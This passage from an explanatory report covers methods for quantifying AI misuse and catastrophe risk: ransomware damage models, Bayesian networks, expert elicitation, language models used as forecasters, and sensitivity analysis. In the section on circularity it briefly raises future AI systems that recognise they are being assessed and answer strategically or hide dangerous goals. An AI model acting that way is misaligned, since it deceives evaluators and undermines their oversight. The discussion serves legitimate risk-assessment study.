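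This property helps explain why, in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the models give lower expected damage with late-2025 AI than without it. One reason is that responses from the language models used in place of experts suggested that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down. The other is that the responses often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges with AI than without it. Suppose the range without AI runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, and the range with AI runs from 8 to 20 with a most likely value of 12. The most likely value rises, but the PERT mean falls from 23.5 to about 12.7. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore be a side effect of how the estimators stated their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues identified this problem themselves, and publishing the distributions lets others check for it elsewhere.

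The estimate combines the distributions using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of yearly damage. Within each round, all the values come from one expert. Suppose one expert expects 5 gangs making 100 attempts each, and another expects 20 gangs making 400 each. Keeping each expert's answers together gives totals of 500 and 8,000 attempts, which average 4,250. Mixing their answers adds two combinations of 2,000 attempts each and lowers the average to 3,125. An outsider who had all the inputs but didn't know this rule could easily get the wrong answer.

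### One parameter from source to result

Murray and colleagues published their small-firm ransomware model in more detail than their others. It covers gangs of about ten people who attack firms with roughly 75 to 250 employees. One parameter is the number of attacks a gang attempts per year without AI.

Hardly anyone publishes counts of failed attacks, so the authors estimated the gang's attempts per year in three ways. First, they assumed that an average attempt takes about five person-days and that six of the ten members work on attacks, which would allow six attempts a week. They halved this because it seemed too much for a small group to coordinate, which gives about 150 a year. Second, they used court and industry records, which suggested three to four successes per person per year. If about 10% of attempts succeed, each person makes about 35 attempts and the gang makes 350. Third, they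 worked backward from income. A gang that wants one ransom payment a month, succeeds in 10% of attempts and gets paid by 30% of its victims needs to make 400 attempts a year.

The authors chose 200, giving most weight to staffing, with 5% and 95% points of 75 and 500. They then multiplied the most likely values:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

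The total is proportional to each factor, so a reader who trusts only the staffing figure can replace 200 with 150 and get about $77 million, and one who trusts the history can use 350 and get about $179 million.

The published working also uses two different success rates. The history and income calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the steps in the finished model multiply to 6.4%. With 6.4%, the history calculation gives about 550 attempts a year and the income calculation gives 625, both above the authors' 95% point.

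That seems to suggest the model understates the risk, but another problem could make it overstate the risk. Most of the historical records count successes per affiliate (the report's term for a whole gang), while the calculation treats them as successes per person. The report assumes elsewhere that there are about 3,000 people in 700 affiliates, or a little over four in each. If the records refer to affiliates of that average size, the history calculation gives only about 130 attempts, even with the lower chance of success. The records of two individual criminals support counting per person, so it isn't clear which reading is right.

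Murray and colleagues also compared their result with known ransom payments. They calculated that with 200 attempts per gang, all 3,000 people would together collect about $600 million in ransoms a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. With 550 attempts, the same calculation gives about $1.7 billion, about twice the Chainalysis figure. So 200 may be a reasonable choice even though two of the three calculations behind it have problems. If the paper had given only the parameter and its range, outsiders could not have found those problems or judged whether they mattered.

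A reader can easily compare the wrong figures when using the estimates with AI. For this scenario, the published table with AI uses answers from simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists. With AI as good as the best systems of October 2025, the most likely number of attempts rises only from 200 to 215, and the most likely yearly damage only from $102 million to $103 million.

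The $102 million estimate without AI and the $103 million estimate with AI come from different methods, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The first is the product of the most likely inputs, while the second is the most common outcome of a simulation. Multiplying the most likely inputs in both cases gives about $260 million with AI, roughly two and a half times the figure without it. The simulation's results also vary widely, with a 5th percentile of about $9 million and a 95th percentile of about $1.75 billion.

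### What the SaferAI report left for later

With this material, an outsider can recalculate one estimate on a calculator. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues published summaries and results without the same detailed working. They promised to release the experts' explanations, the instructions and code for the simulated experts, and an interactive tool for exploring the results. SaferAI has since released the code and said it would publish all nine completed models.

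Even the ransomware model can't be fully reproduced from the report alone. The table of estimates with AI pools the answers of all the simulated experts, so a reader can't use it to repeat the simulation one expert at a time. The tables also show only the final values. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model, and the authors usually accepted the expert's suggested changes, but a reader can't tell which numbers were changed or by how much.

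The report does much better at stating the conditions that would void its estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can get round any safeguards on an AI model, because determined people still could in 2025. If safeguards became reliable, the harm from a protected model would disappear, and the authors suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. They also assume that defenders don't improve their own use of AI in response. The report's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, so its estimates for current AI are out of date.

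The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Many of the inputs depend on scarce and contradictory data, and human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. The rest used simulated experts, which the paper describes as experimental. The link between AI test results and crime is also sometimes weak. For example, the model ties ransom size to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, because some of the puzzles involve cryptography. The paper concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either of the two tests it used. It says the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first.

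This advice limits the report's use for accountability. A government couldn't fairly hold SaferAI to $102 million when SaferAI has told everyone not to rely on that figure. But the government could ask why SaferAI chose 200 attempts and expect an answer, which nobody could do if SaferAI had published only the final number.

### Bayesian networks for thresholds

SaferAI's models estimate how much damage a kind of attack will do. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know whether the risk has crossed a line. Jackson and colleagues argue that the companies' current thresholds are bad at showing this because they treat a model as either having a dangerous ability or not, with no way to show that it probably has the ability or is getting close.

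They propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as how convincing an AI model's scam emails are. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the chances of the second. Every node has a set of probabilities, and learning the state of one node can change the probabilities of the others.

A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write expert-level scam emails. People fall for 3% of such emails and for 1% of ordinary ones, so the expected success rate is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.4%. The developer then runs a test that detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. The test comes back positive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability is now

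(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

and the expected success rate rises to about 2.4%. If the developer had set its threshold at 2%, the test result would have taken the model over it. Anyone with the network could check that conclusion, or work out how reliable the test would have to be to support it.

SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but they are built to run in one direction, from test results to damage. Murray and colleagues say that their networks can't be used to calculate, for instance, how success at one step of an attack changes the chance of success at another. But the networks do show factors that a threshold might hide, such as the number of criminals and how much each attack costs. Two AI models could raise the success rate of an attack by the same amount but cause very different losses if one of them also attracted many more attackers. A network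 like the one Jackson and colleagues describe could include those factors too, but its main advantage is showing how each new piece of evidence should change the estimate.

When an estimate combines expert opinion with real data, the modellers must also publish how much weight they gave the opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest that, where data are sparse, modellers treat an expert's opinion as a certain number of observed cases, with a higher number for confident experts. Suppose an expert thinks that 60% of attempts at some step would succeed, and the modellers count this as 10 cases. If 10 of the next 40 real attempts succeed, the combined estimate is (6 + 10)/50, or 32%. If the modellers had counted the same opinion as 100 cases, the estimate would be (60 + 10)/140, or 50%. An outsider who knew the expert's answer and the real data, but not the weight, couldn't tell which estimate was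 correct.

The number of probabilities to publish can also grow quickly. If three nodes affect a fourth and each of the three has three possible states, the fourth needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 27 combinations. Jackson and colleagues expect people to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. They illustrate their approach with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. Even a modest network could contain hundreds of numbers for an outsider to check, many of which might hardly affect the result.

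## What should be disclosed about the experts behind the numbers?

Murray and colleagues could draw on court records and industry reports to study ransomware without AI. No similar records exist of what criminals would do with an AI system that can solve a given set of hacking puzzles, so the researchers asked experts. Most models of AI risk depend on such answers at some point. To check them, a reader needs to know who the experts were, what the modellers asked and told them, and how the modellers combined their answers into one estimate.

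### Who answers, and what question

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Both numbers matter because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. If specialists who worry about AI are more willing to spend weeks on a study of AI-enabled crime, the panel will be more worried than the profession, and readers could not tell this from the nine answers. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues said that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing, and that few people have both.

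The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about harm from AI at two scales. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, measured against the population at the start, was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A newspaper could report either 62% or 2% as "the chance of an AI disaster by 2050".

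The same panel also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2050 under two scenarios for AI in 2030. The median estimate was 1% if AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 5% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts with different overall estimates might therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and disagree only on how likely each scenario is. Readers can tell which kind of disagreement it is only if the publisher prints the scenarios as the experts saw them.

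The briefing can also shape the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues gave their experts a baseline estimate of each factor without AI, along with descriptions of hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates a little for each harder task. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert overlooked the baseline, but the expert may have meant the lower figure, and a reader would need the expert's written reason to know which.

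### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a version of the IDEA protocol, a form of expert elicitation named after its four stages:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. They also write down their reasons.
2. Discuss. The experts see one another's answers and talk through the differences with a facilitator. They can correct misreadings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
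3. Estimate. Each expert answers again in private.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically.

Experts choose their own level of confidence because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked directly for a 90% range. The organisers then have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose two experts both guess that a gang will make 200 attempts a year and both give a range of 100 to 400, but one is 95% confident in that range and the other only 60%. A common method stretches or shrinks each range in proportion. At 90% confidence, the first expert's range becomes about 105 to 390, and the second's becomes 50 to 500. Murray and colleagues instead fitted probability curves to the answers. If a publisher prints the original ranges without the confidence levels, these two experts look identical.

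SaferAI's experts estimated ten factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, each for AI systems at five levels of ability. That made 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. They did this in their own time, met for an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then gave their final answers. The process can take weeks or months. To reduce the work, the organisers didn't ask about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. Skipping one such step matters little, since going from 85% to 100% raises an attack's chance of success by less than a fifth. But the same improvement on four steps could nearly double that chance, so readers need to know how many steps the organisers skipped.

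Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the best guesses fell from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean the ranges always widened with distance from the average, and 0 would mean no connection. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident in answers far from the group's average as in answers close to it.

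That could be overconfidence, but a specialist who knows something the others don't has good reason to stay confident. The whole group might also be wrong, so the scores can't show who was accurate. They do suggest that the experts meant different things by a "plausible" range. A reader who saw only the combined range wouldn't know this.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 4% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by three, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, and the median is the middle estimate. The table shows the three results, and what happens to each if the most optimistic or most pessimistic expert gives a more extreme estimate.

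| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 4%, 20% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.01%, 4%, 20% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.1%, 4%, 60% | 21.4% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The highest answer dominates the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so an expert who moves from 0.1% to 0.01% more than halves it, and one who answers zero makes it zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which protects it from careless experts but also discards the view of an expert who has seen evidence the others haven't. No rule is right for every panel, so a publisher could choose whichever gave the most convenient answer unless it committed to one in advance.

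The choice between a mean and a median makes a large difference. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Kauk could calculate both because the survey's individual answers are public. MIT reported means for its 24 risks, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so their figures would be hard to compare even if they defined catastrophe in the same way.

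SaferAI gave its experts equal weight by having the simulation pick each of them equally often, so the expected damage is the arithmetic mean of their separate expectations. With the human experts' answers, this mean was higher than the damage in at least three-quarters of the simulated years. One expert can produce such a result. If eight experts expect $100 million in damage and the ninth expects $10 billion, the mean is $1.2 billion, far from what any of them expects.

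The main alternative to equal weights is a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. The organisers mix these with the real questions and score each expert on how often the truth falls where the expert's ranges imply it should, and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

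Weighting experts by their scores on calibration questions can concentrate the weight on very few people. Suppose each expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions, and one expert's ranges contain the truth nine times while another's do so only four times. Someone whose 90% ranges were reliable would score four or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert's weight would be close to zero. A panel of nine might in effect become a panel of two. Outsiders would need to see the calibration questions, the scores and the weights to know which experts' opinions the estimate reflected.

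For catastrophes, it is also unclear what the calibration questions should be about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters' and subject experts' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had differed by a factor of about eight, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions, so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

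Questions about AI progress might separate the groups better. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Calibrating on geopolitics would therefore favour the people who did worst on AI, while calibrating on AI progress would favour company leaders, who have the most money at stake. A person can also be good at predicting what AI will be able to do without being good at predicting whom it will harm. Equal weighting avoids these choices, so it is a reasonable default for now, but it gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one.

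### Language models in place of experts

Human experts gave estimates for only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios because the others would have needed thousands more. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues wrote five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different skills and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

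On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the total is about 11 times lower, and if three are, it is 37 times lower. In the full model, the increase in risk due to AI could be more than ten times larger with the human answers than with the simulated ones.

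Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the comparison suggests that the damage figures for the other eight scenarios may be too low. The simulated experts also varied less than the humans did. They might really have agreed, or they might have varied less because all five were the same model with different instructions, in which case their narrow spread is a poor guide to the true uncertainty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted a smaller increase in risk from a more capable AI system, even though their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. Readers can find such contradictions only in the separate answers for each level of ability.

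One clear advantage of simulated experts for accountability is that an outsider with the instructions and code can ask the same model the same questions again, which is impractical with a panel of busy professionals. The outsider also needs to know how many times the publisher ran the questions. Kauk found that differences between models' answers were only moderately repeatable from a single run, with a reliability of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85.

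### A panel made up of AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard, updated weekly, on which AI models rather than people forecast catastrophes. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on a general index of AI capabilities, taking at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

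The headline forecast is the median of the four forecasts. On 10 September, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A few months earlier, the human experts had answered a similar question with 0.3%, 2% and 5%. For 2050, the lowest of the four forecasts was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must have averaged 6%, and the mean of all four was about 5.3%.

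The Institute publishes each model's forecast as well as the median. The panel changes as stronger models appear. If the median rises from one week to the next, readers can use the individual forecasts to check whether the existing models' forecasts changed or a new model with a higher estimate was added.

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts AI forecasts mainly because AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems can't be statistically distinguished from superforecasters on its test, although the human forecasts date from 2024. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's current price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably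 beaten that price. Good results on those questions may therefore depend a lot on the market price, and no market offers a trustworthy price for a catastrophe in 2050.

The dashboard also reports how the forecasts change under different assumptions. If AI progress over the next six months is faster than the models forecast, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high. This figure deserves less trust than the headline forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on "if this, then what" questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander adds that both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and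 it did.

### The problem of circularity

AI models that estimate the danger of AI are assessing systems like themselves, a problem that Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". In SaferAI's study, for example, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to define the abilities of the best current AI, then asked the same model how much crime an AI with those abilities would cause.

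Language models asked for risk estimates may repeat what people have already written. Kauk put the question about extinction and disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably echo published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If so, the models' agreement is not independent evidence, and treating them as 241 extra experts would count the same human opinions again.

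*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary forecasts. The models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that the models inherited them from their training data. A person who consults a model may then take its agreement as confirmation when both are making the same mistake. Copying can't fully explain AIRO's forecasts, since its figure for 2050 is three times the human panel's. But its models search the web, where they can find that panel's forecasts, so the two sources aren't independent.

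Training could also push the models' answers in a particular direction. All four models on the dashboard at its launch were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in how dangerous their products appear. There is no evidence that either company has trained its models to give reassuring forecasts, and the models' estimate is higher than the human experts'. Jackson and colleagues worry more about future systems, which might recognise that someone is assessing them and answer strategically. If an AI system were hiding dangerous goals, its estimate of the chance of such systems existing would be unreliable.

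Model-made estimates can still have value despite these problems. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar answers when trained without published estimates, which would help show whether they are repeating those estimates or making their own judgements. In the meantime, a publisher should identify the models, release the prompts and raw answers, and keep model forecasts separate from human ones. Kauk released the prompts, raw answers and code. The publisher also has to answer for the result, because a parliament can't hold a language model to account by questioning it, as it can with a human expert.

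### Names, individual answers and reasons

Organisers often promise human experts anonymity. In MIT's study, participants rated each risk anonymously over three rounds and saw their peers' reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that this limits the pressure to conform. The panel included staff of large companies and government safety institutes. Some of them might have hesitated to give a high rating to a risk that their employer creates or regulates if their name would appear beside the rating.

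But anonymity also hides conflicts of interest and gaps in expertise. MIT quotes one participant who wrote that "even with safety measures in place, the potential for catastrophic misuse remains". A reader can't tell whether the participant tests AI models for a living or manages risk at a bank. The case for naming experts is strongest when they are judging their own employer's product, as when one developer surveyed its staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later criticised that survey.

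Organisers can get most of the benefits of both disclosure and anonymity by publishing a list of participants, with their employers and financial interests, and separately publishing the answers under codes such as "Expert 4". This would protect individuals fairly well in a panel of 272, but colleagues could probably work out who gave which answers in a panel of nine. For a panel that small, the organisers might state only how many participants had a stake in the result. Each expert should keep the same code throughout, so that outsiders can repeat a simulation like SaferAI's, which keeps each expert's answers together.

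Individual answers let readers apply their own averaging rule, remove an expert they distrust, and see whether a panel has split into camps. To understand a split, readers also need the experts' reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. A median of 2% doesn't reveal that reason, but readers who know it can investigate it by looking at how governments have responded to earlier disasters, and the two sides could examine it further in a structured debate.

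Experts may explain their reasons less freely if they know everything will be published, and a detailed account of how an attack would work could help an attacker. An organiser can remove dangerous details and still publish the numbers. But if the organiser publishes only an average, readers have to trust both the experts and whoever calculated it.

### Separating the evidence for and against

Even a complete set of individual probabilities may not show why experts disagree. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes together the evidence that something will happen, the evidence that it won't, and ignorance.

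Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

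For a catastrophe, Lohn proposes recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

With these definitions, the two groups could hold the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' probability would be 0.1% if their numbers were C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group's would be 25% if theirs were C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but differ over how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't think this is what the real groups meant, since their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. But nobody had asked them, and the published probabilities aren't enough to tell.

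Combining the beliefs of several experts in this system is harder. Suppose two independent experts assign beliefs of 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined belief of about 4%. Yager's rule, which treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. These rules assume independent evidence, which is doubtful when most AI experts have read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works much like a geometric mean.

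Lohn admits that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, that experts have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and that all of these numbers are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Publishers would also need to disclose which combination rule they used. His practical advice is much simpler and seems sound. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it.

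The two extra questions would be especially useful when a developer describes a risk in words rather than numbers. A developer might call a risk "very low" because it has tested its model thoroughly and found good evidence that the model can't cause the harm, or because it has looked only briefly and found nothing alarming. In Lohn's terms, belief is close to zero in both cases, but plausibility is low in the first and high in the second.

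## How does sensitivity analysis show which assumptions decide the result?

Few outsiders have time to check every number in a published risk model, and sensitivity analysis helps them decide where to start. Many modellers confuse it with uncertainty analysis, but Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a result is, and sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among the inputs.

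### An invented model

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk that someone uses its AI system to cause a catastrophe. It multiplies four inputs: the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that the system's safeguards fail, the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and the chance that a successful attack is catastrophic. All the numbers are invented. The last three columns show how the result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

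| Input | Central value | Range | Lowest yearly risk (per 10,000) | Highest yearly risk (per 10,000) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 25-fold |
| Chance safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 25-fold |
| Chance the attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 100-fold |
| Chance the harm is catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4-fold |

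The central values give 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. An outsider with one day to review this model should spend most of it on the evidence for the 0.02.

The ranking reflects how uncertain the developer is about each input, not how much the developer could reduce the risk by changing it. When the inputs are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result, and the chance of success ranks first only because its range is the widest. If better safeguards failed 2% of the time instead of 10%, the risk would fall to a fifth of its old level, regardless of where safeguard failure ranked.

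Readers may care more about whether the result could cross a limit. Suppose a government considers any risk above 1 in 1,000 a year unacceptable. A break-even calculation finds the value an input must reach to bring the result to that limit. The chance of success would have to reach 0.2, the top of its range. Reaching the limit by changing any other input alone would require a value outside that input's range: five attempts a year, safeguards that always fail, or attacks that are always catastrophic when they succeed.

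Changing two inputs together can also push the risk past 1 in 1,000. This happens with 1.6 attempts a year and safeguards that fail 32% of the time, both well inside their ranges. If all four inputs take their low values, the risk is 2 in 10 million. If all four take their high values, it is 5%, which is 50 times the highest figure in the table.

### What changing one input at a time misses

The table misses these results because the inputs interact, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Raising the chance that safeguards fail to 0.5 adds 4 in 10,000 to the risk, and raising the chance of success to 0.2 adds 9 in 10,000. Raising both adds 49 in 10,000, which is more than the 13 in 10,000 the two separate increases add up to.

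Saltelli and colleagues picture each combination of inputs as a point in a box, with the central values in the middle. Someone who changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point they test lies within the largest ball that fits in the box. That ball fills about 31% of the box with four inputs and about 0.25% with ten.

Changing one input at a time is adequate for linear models, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. About a third of the papers still used this method. Researchers may choose it because the answer is easy to interpret, or because a full analysis can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

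### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

To vary all four inputs at once, the developer has to decide how plausible each value is. Suppose it treats the inputs as independent and each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The 90% interval of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the chance of success, the standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

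ln(0.2 / 0.002) / 3.29 ≈ 1.40

and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1.96. The same calculation gives 0.96 each for attempts and safeguards and 0.18 for severity.

Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add too. The total variance is about 4.05, of which the chance of success contributes 48%. The standard deviation of the result's logarithm is √4.05, or about 2.01, so the 90% interval extends by a factor of 27 in each direction, from about 4 in a million to 2.7 in 1,000. There is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above the government's limit. Knowing the chance of success exactly would shrink the factor of 27 to about 11, while knowing the severity exactly would shrink it only to about 25.

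The ranges also affect the headline figure. The median result is 1 in 10,000, but the highest results raise the mean to roughly 1 in 1,300, about 7.6 times the median. The mean is the developer's overall probability, because it averages over everything the developer considers possible. A developer that published these ranges with a headline of 1 in 10,000 would understate the risk implied by its own inputs.

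Lognormal curves can produce probabilities slightly above 1. This happens in about 1% of simulated draws, and capping those values at 1 lowers the mean by only about 6%.

### Variance-based indices

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol' indices, extend this method to models that aren't simple products. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ for a result Y is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result once Xᵢ is known. The index is the share of the variance that people could expect to remove by learning the input's true value. An input's total index also includes every interaction in which it takes part. As *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) explains, the gap between the two indices measures interaction when the inputs are independent.

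The next table gives several measures for the invented model. The last column, Borgonovo's delta, is explained further on.

| Input | Share of variance of log risk | First-order index of risk itself | Total index of risk itself | Borgonovo's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 24% | 3% | 63% | 0.18 |
| Chance safeguards fail | 24% | 3% | 63% | 0.18 |
| Chance the attempt succeeds | 48% | 11% | 87% | 0.30 |
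| Chance the harm is catastrophic | 4% | 0.3% | 17% | 0.07 |

On the log scale, the inputs don't interact and the shares add up to 100%. On the ordinary scale, the first-order indices add up to 17%, and the other 83% comes from interactions, mostly in the rare draws where several inputs are high together. The total indices add up to far more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input involved. One publisher could therefore report that the chance of success accounts for 48% of the uncertainty, another could report 11% for the same model, and both would be right. Readers need to know which scale and which index a publisher used.

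A recent example concerns the superintelligence that worries Hubinger. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI that does AI research could keep progress accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. In the model, this happens only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power grows fast enough. Tadepalli drew values for six inputs 200,000 times, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws.

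Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens. Learning all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% or so depends on how efficiency combines with those inputs. The acceleration happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is a widely followed measure of progress, but learning it alone would remove almost none of the uncertainty. Researchers who want to settle this question should therefore measure efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

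The 49% figure is the share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence, and different distributions would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### When inputs move together

All of these calculations treat the inputs as independent. But if the developer's system is more capable than the developer thinks, it will probably attract more attackers and give each of them more help. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to rise together.

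Suppose the logarithms of the four inputs all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The variance of the total then gains a term for each pair:

4.05 + 2 × 0.5 × (sum of σᵢσⱼ over the six pairs) ≈ 4.05 + 5.11 = 9.16

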